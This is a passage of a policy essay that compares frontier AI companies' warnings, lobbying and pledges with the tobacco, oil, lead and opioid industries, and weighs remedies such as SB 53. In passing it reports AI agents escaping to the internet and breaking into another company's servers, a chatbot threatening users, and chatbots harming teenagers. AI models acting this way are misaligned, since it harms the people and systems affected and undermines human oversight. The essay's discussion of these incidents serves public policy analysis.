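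Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But OpenAI has answered a similar demand from Florida, which in September asked the judge in its own case to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. He defended OpenAI by pointing to its actions, which is the kind of answer that matters under the conduct view, but outsiders would need access to the company's records to check it. The judge had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November.

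### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made a related accusation on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center added that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

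*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The signatories include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, and some have a stake in the matter. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's AI company xAI, now runs another AI firm. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, co-founded the climate campaign 350.org with Bill McKibben, who also signed. The number of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it isn't evidence about what Anthropic has done.

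The charge of racing applies to every frontier AI company, and the introduction to the statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. The charge specific to Anthropic is that it profits from a reputation for caution that it hasn't earned. The closest precedent is the "light" cigarette, which reassured worried smokers who might otherwise have quit. Safety branding could reassure engineers and investors who would otherwise stay away from frontier AI. But the cigarette companies had internal evidence that light brands were no safer. For the comparison to hold, a critic would need evidence that people inside Anthropic knew its safety work made little difference.

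Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. This is one person's judgement of their priorities, and Coxon did not publish documents to support it. Anthropic replied that it had "always been transparent" about AI's risks and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Coxon's complaint was about how Anthropic behaved, not what it had hidden, so its claim of transparency doesn't answer him.

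The statement singles out the company that has warned most, so an executive elsewhere could conclude that saying less is safer.

### Who can act on a warning

A warning on a cigarette packet works because the buyer can choose not to buy it. People who have never used Claude, or who live in countries where Anthropic has no customers, have no comparable way to avoid a catastrophe that Amodei describes on television. On this point, the view that AI companies differ from past industries because they haven't stayed silent fails, since telling people about a risk isn't the same as asking their permission.

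A warning can still help bystanders if their governments act on it. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of advanced AI, with oversight like that of aviation, according to the OECD's *Anthropic CEO Advocates Stronger AI Regulation Amid Potential Risks* (2026). Warnings from inside an industry carry more weight than warnings from outsiders. In 1922 the US Public Health Service could set aside a chemist's letter about lead dust, but it would have found the same letter from General Motors much harder to ignore.

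A public warning can protect people only if it is specific and the company doesn't fight the rules the warning calls for. A legislator could write a rule from the dates on which OpenAI's staff saw agents escaping, or from METR's finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not from a figure like "one in four". If an executive warns voters of disaster while the company's lobbyists block the resulting bill, voters lose the only protection the warning offered them.

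### The case for staying in the race

Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer by doing safety research there and pushing rivals to match its standards. This is a serious defence against the conduct view because it gives a good reason that would make carrying on acceptable.

Anthropic does good by competing only if its safety research and example lower the risk of catastrophe more than the competition raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic did not exist. Its research and example take off three percentage points, but competition from Anthropic makes other companies hurry, which adds two. The chance is then 19%, so Anthropic has done some good by staying. If the hurry adds five points instead, the chance is 22% and the company should never have started. Nobody has measured either effect, and the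 people best placed to estimate them own shares whose value depends on the answer. Some critics in the AI safety movement think the hurry is by far the larger effect, because Anthropic's founders first helped OpenAI scale up its models and then created a strong competitor to it.

Every competitor can make the same argument. If each of five companies stays in the race because it believes the other four are less careful, the race continues even though all five would prefer to slow down. An agreement would solve this, but companies that agree to slow down can be sued. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to do so. In June, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided Anthropic's global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

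### Marketing and favourable rules

Sceptics think the companies don't deserve credit for warnings that help them sell. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports the charge that Anthropic uses "doom marketing", advertising its products by describing them as dangerously good. It also reports that the June blog post came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*).

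Musk and Altman were warning about AI before they had any AI models to sell, which counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing. The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. Another of Amodei's critics complains that he has fed the public's negative view of AI and the opposition to new data centres (Fortune, 2026). The website The State of AI points out that a prospectus that describes the danger frankly gives plaintiffs' lawyers a signed admission. However, a company's own staff could contradict a prospectus that plays the danger down. The warnings may attract investors while putting off voters, so the marketing theory may be partly right.

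Asked about the charge that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater", Amodei said that outsiders could already verify some of the company's claims and that others would depend on the future (CBS News). His motive for warning the public does not settle whether the warnings are true. A company that sells water filters has an interest in warning people about lead pipes, but its warnings may still be accurate.

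David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, makes a more specific charge of "regulatory capture". He says Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and free models.

The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October 2026, is a good test of that theory and doesn't fit it very well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Rules that weak would not keep many competitors out. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which would benefit every large AI company. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

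Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill asked for too little. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language and left out some things it wanted, partly because they were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for, even if it would like more. He is right about how Congress reads such drafts, because later bargaining usually starts from the circulated text. The bill is therefore better evidence than Amodei's essays of what Anthropic will settle for.

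### Pledges and delays

Steps that cost a company something are better evidence than speeches. In 2026 Anthropic took steps in both directions.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally when its safeguards were not ready. The argument for the change was that a company that pauses alone falls behind and does little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called the result "a vicious cycle", because looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster pace encourages further loosening. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw the change as a signal to customers that Anthropic was "open for business". She already had a low opinion of the old policy, which she thought focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots do now. Khlaaf was criticising a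 public announcement, which undercuts the claim in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges.

In October Amodei said Anthropic had also kept a model called Mythos from release for four months on safety grounds and had turned away companies under Chinese state control (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*). The Next Web noted that Anthropic then released a version of its most powerful model four days before filing to sell shares. The delay presumably cost Anthropic revenue, but the timing of the release suggests a limit to how long the company would wait.

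On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so the delay does little to answer the conduct view. It shows that a company can slow down alone without collapsing, which weakens the February argument a little. But Anthropic chose this delay, whereas the old pledge was meant to apply even when stopping was inconvenient. Robert Kehoe's promise to stop selling leaded petrol if anyone proved it dangerous had the same weakness, because the company that made it also decided when it applied.

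### What the other companies lobbied for

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all warned about the risks of advanced AI, and all three opposed the most prominent state bill to address those risks. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it.

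| Company | What its leaders or researchers have said | What it has asked governments for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One chance in four that AI's future goes very badly | Mandatory outside testing, but also a bill that would override some state laws |
| OpenAI | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity | A licensing agency in 2023, then relief from state AI laws in 2025 |
| Google | Human-level AI could cause severe harm | Federal law that overrides state rules on frontier models, 2025 |
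| Meta | Humanity must keep control of superintelligence | Lighter rules, and it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code in 2025 |

A company can oppose one bill and still be sincere in its warnings. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead of the states, and a single national law would be easier to follow than fifty state laws. The argument would be more convincing if Congress had been about to pass such a law. By November 2026 Congress still hadn't regulated frontier AI, so overriding state laws in the meantime would have left companies to decide for themselves how to handle most of the risk.

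Of the four, Meta most resembles the older industries on this point. It has said the least about catastrophe, and in 2025 it set up a political fund to support state candidates who favour light regulation of AI. OpenAI's position has changed the most. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have sincerely changed his mind because of competition from China, but he was still warning that the technology was dangerous.

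## Which policies the comparisons support

Courts eventually made Purdue, Meta and the cigarette makers pay, so a company that hides a hazard today risks having to pay too. How much that risk restrains the company depends on how long it expects to go before paying. For each industry, the table gives the number of years from when insiders first had good evidence of the harm to the first binding US rule on it, and to the first major penalty or settlement.

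| Industry | First internal evidence | First binding US rule | First major penalty or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925, a confidential letter from Ethyl's researcher | 1973, EPA limits (48 years) | None for exhaust |
| Cigarettes | 1953, Teague's survey for Reynolds | 1966, warning on packets (13 years) | 1998, settlement with 46 states (45 years) |
| Fossil fuels | 1977, Black's briefing to Exxon | 2010, limits on carbon dioxide from new cars (33 years) | None by December 2026 (49 years so far) |
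| OxyContin | 2000, reports of abuse that Purdue admitted receiving | 2001, new label (1 year) | 2007, guilty plea and $634.5 million (7 years) |
| Social media | 2019, Meta's slide on body image | 2026, court-approved limits on Meta (7 years) | 2026, New Mexico verdict of $375 million (7 years) |

Choosing different dates changes the delays, sometimes by a lot. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol in 1924, which would remove that delay altogether, but the bans did not last. Exxon's 1982 briefing is a better starting point than Black's poor forecast and shortens the fossil fuel delay to 28 years. If the federal prosecutors were right that Purdue knew of significant abuse by about 1997, the OxyContin figures become 4 and 10 years. The European Union's Digital Services Act began to bind the largest platforms in 2023, so the social media figure for Europe would be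 four years. Cigarette regulation looks fast only because a mild warning counts as a rule. Congress gave a regulator power over nicotine in 2009, 46 years after Brown & Williamson's lawyer had called it addictive.

Part of any delay in regulation is ordinary political slowness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* includes the history of the modern seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and the US government required in new cars from 1968. The requirement took nine years even though nobody was hiding evidence that belts worked. The five industries are also famous for going badly, so their average delay would overstate how long a typical hazard goes unregulated.

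OxyContin had the shortest delay, and it was the only one of the five products that already had a regulator with power over it. On most choices of date, rules came before penalties, and two of the industries have never paid a major penalty for the harm. AI is ahead of this schedule in one respect, because two sets of rules took effect before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), and California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026.

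### Lawsuits and published files

Delay weakens a lawsuit as a deterrent. Suppose a company gains $2 billion by hiding a hazard and expects an even chance of a $10 billion penalty. If the penalty comes in seven years and the company discounts future money at 8% a year, the expected penalty is worth about $2.9 billion today, so hiding the hazard doesn't pay. If the penalty comes in thirty years, it is worth only about $0.5 billion today, so hiding the hazard pays. The managers who made the decision will probably also have retired after thirty years.

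Even a prompt verdict may do little about harm that nobody can undo. A court can't restore a child's lost IQ points, and the company may not be able to pay. The government agreed to collect only $225 million of Purdue's $5.5 billion in penalties. Anthropic has told investors that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Lawsuits are therefore a reasonable remedy for present harm, where there are injured people and a solvent company, but a poor one for loss of control.

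An early case from computing shows another limit. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program he intended only to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under a new federal computer crime law and was sentenced to probation, a fine and community service. Convicting him did not change the internet's design, so the weaknesses his program had exploited remained.

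If OpenAI settled with the states, requiring it to publish its files, as the cigarette companies had to under their 1998 settlement, would serve the public just as well with one change. An AI company's files may describe ways to attack computers or speed up research, whereas old cigarette memos don't help anybody make a deadlier cigarette. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that companies can usually publish general accounts of a risk but should first report specific weaknesses to whoever can fix them. A judge could apply the same division to files from discovery. Meta's settlement is a worse model because the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

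Lawsuits also give companies a reason to write less down. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell quote published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a possible design fault by email, because an opposing lawyer may find the message. They propose making the records compulsory, with full versions for regulators and redacted ones for the public. Courts could then compare a defendant's records with those of its rivals, and a company with thin records would look worse than one with full ones.

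### Disclosure that somebody checks

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set up the panel in September 2024 after vetoing SB 1047, and it reported in June 2025. It drew its main lesson, "trust but verify", from tobacco and energy. Developers know most about their own products, so governments should use that knowledge, but outsiders should be able to check the companies' claims.

On tobacco, the panel emphasises how the companies shaped the first federal rule. They lobbied for a single line on the packet, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rule then overrode stronger state efforts. This history supports disclosure laws but also shows a risk in them, because a company can follow a weak rule and use it as a defence, as cigarette makers later did in court.

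On energy, the panel describes a 1980 American Petroleum Institute booklet that promoted fossil fuels, played down climate risk and misrepresented scientists' views. Six months earlier, Stanford engineer John Laurmann had told the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The panel argues that outside assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed, but this is doubtful because academic and government scientists were already making forecasts as good as Exxon's, and governments did little with them. The energy case better supports a rule against misleading statements. Nicotine is a better precedent for compulsory disclosure, because tobacco companies knew more than the Surgeon General.

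The panel cautioned that AI companies may have different motives from the tobacco and oil companies, since many AI companies have called for transparency and many have published safety plans. But it said it was too early to tell whether real accountability would follow from those declarations.

Its positive examples are pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where rules made products safer without ruining an industry. Seat belts show that a safety requirement need not spoil the product, but a belt is a proven device that a regulator can require, and nobody has an equivalent for a misaligned model. Building codes improved through trial and error, which works because the whole trade can learn from one collapsed building, and the harm, though terrible, is limited. Trial and error is much better suited to chatbot design than to preventing loss of control.

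The legislature took up a good deal of the panel's advice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, cites the panel's work in its opening findings, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, presented it as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Its strictest duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Those companies must:

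- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments, and of any outside evaluators' role, with each new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is the closest AI law comes to applying the lesson of the Frank Statement and Exxon's advertisements. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so Anthropic probably would not have violated it by saying in 2026 that all its bioweapon filters were running, since it believed they were. Companies may redact what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the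 full text for five years.

Most of the bill's weaknesses come from its amendments. According to a California Legislature analysis, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The new maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the strictest group. The bill also sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so a company with a poor safety plan can comply by publishing it.

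The July 2026 breach was the first real test of the incident rule. The state said the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. Agents had broken into another company's servers, but nobody had died and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as a catastrophe under SB 53. The panel had advised starting with a narrow definition so that a few clear reports would not get lost among thousands of trivial ones, but it wanted officials to review and widen the definition as they learned. Reporting systems in aviation and medicine also collect near misses and equipment faults, which lets officials catch problems before people die. Under a rule that excludes near misses, the state learns of a problem only after a disaster.

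After SB 53's first year, Singer and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen the groups that evaluate models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compares. People who do this work often go on to work for AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California panel and helped to write *Trust but Verify*, is now at Anthropic, and one of that study's advisers is now at OpenAI. Neither move shows that the advice was biased, but it would be better if fewer of the state's experts went to work for the companies they assess.

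In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills on outside checks. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates independent organisations that can verify the safety of AI systems from January 2027. The other bill sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Verification is voluntary, and the companies that most need checking are the least likely to volunteer, although insurers or large customers might insist on it.

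### Independent research

The leaded petrol case best supports paying outsiders to do research, because hardly anyone else had the money to check Kehoe's work. The other industries support it less. Doll and Hill, for example, worked without the cigarette companies' help, and their findings still took decades to change policy.

Outsiders who study AI mainly lack access. The California panel found that companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that safety researchers need to run, such as tricking a model into breaking its own rules. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Security researchers already have similar protection. A safe harbor would require very little of companies, but it helps only with models that outsiders can use,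 which excludes the model behind the July breach.

Casper and colleagues also point out that benchmarks favour harms that are simple to measure, and that companies choose which findings to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company patched it but never published a full account of what had gone wrong. More grants to universities would not fix this, because the companies hold the missing evidence.

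Research still needs funding, which industry and government can provide together. Since 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and chooses its own scientists. A similar fund for AI, with compulsory contributions and no company veto, would avoid giving companies the kind of control Ethyl had over the Bureau of Mines.

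### Whistleblowers

The first big set of tobacco documents came from a paralegal who copied them, and the Instagram slides came from Frances Haugen. Employees can reveal evidence that nobody outside thought to ask for. This applies fully to AI, where much of the important evidence is in internal messages and test results.

Ordinary whistleblower law is poorly suited to AI because it mostly covers reports of illegal acts. The California panel gives the example of a company releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, which may be dangerous without being illegal. SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law has been broken. It also voids contracts that would stop them from reporting and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The exit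 agreements that OpenAI used until 2024 could not lawfully block a report protected by SB 53 today.

The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protections is who qualifies for them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post notice of workers' rights. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and no longer covers contractors. A safety engineer who saw the June alert at OpenAI would probably qualify, but an economist who thought the company was hiding bad news about jobs would not.

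The protection also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power over the problem, not reports to newspapers. Haugen gave her documents to a journalist, and much of the pressure on Meta came from publication. A fair argument for this limit is that a leaked file could contain something dangerous. The law would be stronger if it protected publication after a regulator had ignored a report for some months, which is close to the proposal in the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter.

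Employees who report harm that is already happening have even less protection. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. So an employee who learned that a chatbot was pushing individual teenagers towards suicide would have to rely on older laws that protect people who report illegal acts.

### Approval before sale

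OxyContin caused serious harm even though regulators had approved it, which is a reason for caution about licensing AI models like medicines. Approval would be much less reliable for a chatbot, because a chatbot has far more uses than a painkiller.

Some scholars would go further and shift the burden of proof to companies. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes the precautionary principle as requiring a technology's promoters to show benefits that justify its spread. This would reverse Kehoe's rule, but it would not have stopped OxyContin, because the drug did relieve pain. Most AI models would also pass such a test easily, because they have real benefits too.

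Pesticide regulation is a more promising model than drug regulation. In the system the California panel describes, regulators study a product's toxicity, human exposure and effects on wildlife before it is sold, and review it again as the science changes. They can grant conditional approval, or an exemption in an emergency. Each approval covers particular crops and doses, so a farmer who sprays a different crop breaks the law. An AI regulator could approve particular uses, such as a companion chatbot for teenagers or a system that recommends drug doses, without requiring approval for general office work.

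Approval at the point of sale comes too late to guard against loss of control. The model that did most of the damage in July 2026 was never on sale. The panel notes that rules on dangerous biological research apply inside the laboratory, whether or not anyone plans to release a product. An equivalent for AI would require a company to satisfy an outside evaluator before using a highly capable model internally or giving it internet access.

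The EU's principle of proportionality, which advocates of licensing sometimes overlook, requires any EU measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* applies this principle to the tests that regulators can demand from developers. If a cheaper test would give the same information, the regulator should require that one.

### Acting before proof

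The court in the Ethyl case let the EPA act on a significant risk without proof of harm, and Exxon's forecasts show how much a government can lose by waiting. The California panel also supports acting before harm is proven. It counts modelling and historical cases as evidence alongside observed injuries, and cites the British government's Stern Review, which estimated that ignoring climate change would cost 5% to 20% of global output a year and cutting emissions about 1%, though nobody can confidently make a similar estimate for AI.

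*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that requiring a high standard of proof before governments act makes evidence harder to get, because it blocks the rules that would produce it. Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

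They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, shutdown procedures and incident reports. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since adopted versions of at least five through SB 53.

They also present three unlabelled quotations and ask the reader to guess which concern AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against climate action. The quotations sound alike, but this gives only limited support to the comparison because the evidence of harm differed when they were made. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so asking for more proof was unreasonable, whereas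 in 2024 there was little evidence that AI models had caused mass casualties.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, have a reasonable reply. Their 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, asked for a high standard of evidence only where the policy is "highly committal", meaning costly or hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposals too vague to act on. They also complained that five of its seventeen authors, among them Meta's vice president of AI research, had not disclosed their ties to companies. Readers should have been told, but the ties don't refute the argument. Bommasani then became a lead writer of the California report, which recommends several of the process rules on the list, and the two sides now mostly agree on those rules.

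Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), disagree more deeply. They argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, since there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate, and that governments should not act on speculative numbers. They are right that the numbers are speculative, because people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% have nothing like the physics and temperature record that Exxon's scientists had. But a risk that nobody can estimate may be large or small, so this argument doesn't support doing nothing any more than it supports a ban.

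A government needs more evidence to justify a more expensive rule. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by a tenth is worth having if that chance is above 1 in 10,000. A halt to frontier training that costs $500 billion a year and halves the chance is worth having only if it is above 1 in 10. Someone could sincerely support the first rule and oppose the second on the same evidence. This calculation doesn't work if the disaster is human extinction, which has no sensible price, and that is a large part of why people who fear extinction and people who don't misunderstand each other's arguments about bans.

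Process rules have drawbacks, although Casper and colleagues treat the cost of one unnecessary registration as negligible. A published safety plan can reassure the public without making anything safer, which scholars call "transparency washing". To prevent this, the panel says disclosures should be public so that journalists and researchers can test them, and officials should decide in advance how they will use the information.

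### Bans and pauses

Leaded petrol is the only one of the five products that governments have generally banned, and refiners had a substitute for it. Cigarettes, oil and opioids are still legal.

The lead comparison supports bans on particular features when the company can remove the feature and keep the product. Meta deleted the rule that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children, and people who use the chatbots for other things lost nothing. The precedent supports banning that conduct at every company, but not banning models above a certain capability.

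The history of leaded petrol also includes a pause, which campaigners seldom mention. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, but over the next seven months the Surgeon General's committee ran only a small study that left out children. Sales then resumed and continued for half a century. The pause made things worse in one way, since the industry could afterwards cite an official study.

A pause in AI development could go the same way. When Anthropic delayed a training run for six weeks, it named the security and alignment work it would do in that time, but no outsider decides whether that work is good enough. In early December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator proposed a bill to slow AI development, described as setting "speed limits" in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The 1925 pause suggests checking any such bill for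 who does the research during the slowdown, who pays for it, how long the research needs, and what result would stop development from starting again.

### How borrowed lessons go wrong

Because of the tobacco files, people expect to find a damning memo. A regulator who waits for one will act late and will reward whichever company writes the least down. The lead industry is the better comparison here, because lead makers did so little research on the public that there may never have been much for historians to find. For AI, much of the relevant evidence is already public, so officials can act on it without a leak. OpenAI, for example, has published how its older model handled users with psychosis and the dates on which its staff saw agents reach the internet.

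AI products vary more than cigarettes do. A companion chatbot for teenagers, an unreleased research model and a model that anyone can download can harm different people, so they need different rules. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a reasonable, if rough, way to find developers whose models might cause a catastrophe. It is not a test of whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely 14-year-old, since a much smaller model can be unsafe too. The California panel advised lawmakers to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule and to use computing power only as a first filter.

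The tobacco comparison also makes it easy to overlook benefits. Society loses little when cigarette sales fall, so a regulator runs little risk of restricting them too much. Cutting off a useful medicine can kill people, as the switch from prescription opioids to heroin after 2010 suggests, and AI models are more like the medicine. The panel recommends assessing marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine.

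Foreign competitors matter for rules on how companies train models, but not for rules on what they sell to Americans. The United States could take lead out of its own petrol whatever other countries did, and seat belts did not make American car makers less competitive. A rule on AI products sold to Americans can bind a Chinese developer as easily as a Californian one, just as imported cars need seat belts. But a US rule on training does not bind developers abroad. The panel points out that computing, like the climate, is hard to govern one place at a time, and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company with few staff and influential models. A unilateral halt in California would protect nobody from a dangerous model built elsewhere, so for loss of control the useful comparison is with climate treaties, which have been slow and have left gaps.

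The last mistake is to treat every request for evidence as a doubt campaign. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies the evidence in public comments on AI sent to US regulators. It separates "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the options towards the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens the options. Both can be sincere, and a company's comment may contain the best data available. A practical check is whether the people who ask for more evidence also support the rules that would produce it, and whether they will name a finding that would change their minds. A researcher who opposes a licensing law but wants compulsory incident reports passes this check, while Robert Kehoe fails it because he never specified what would count as proof.
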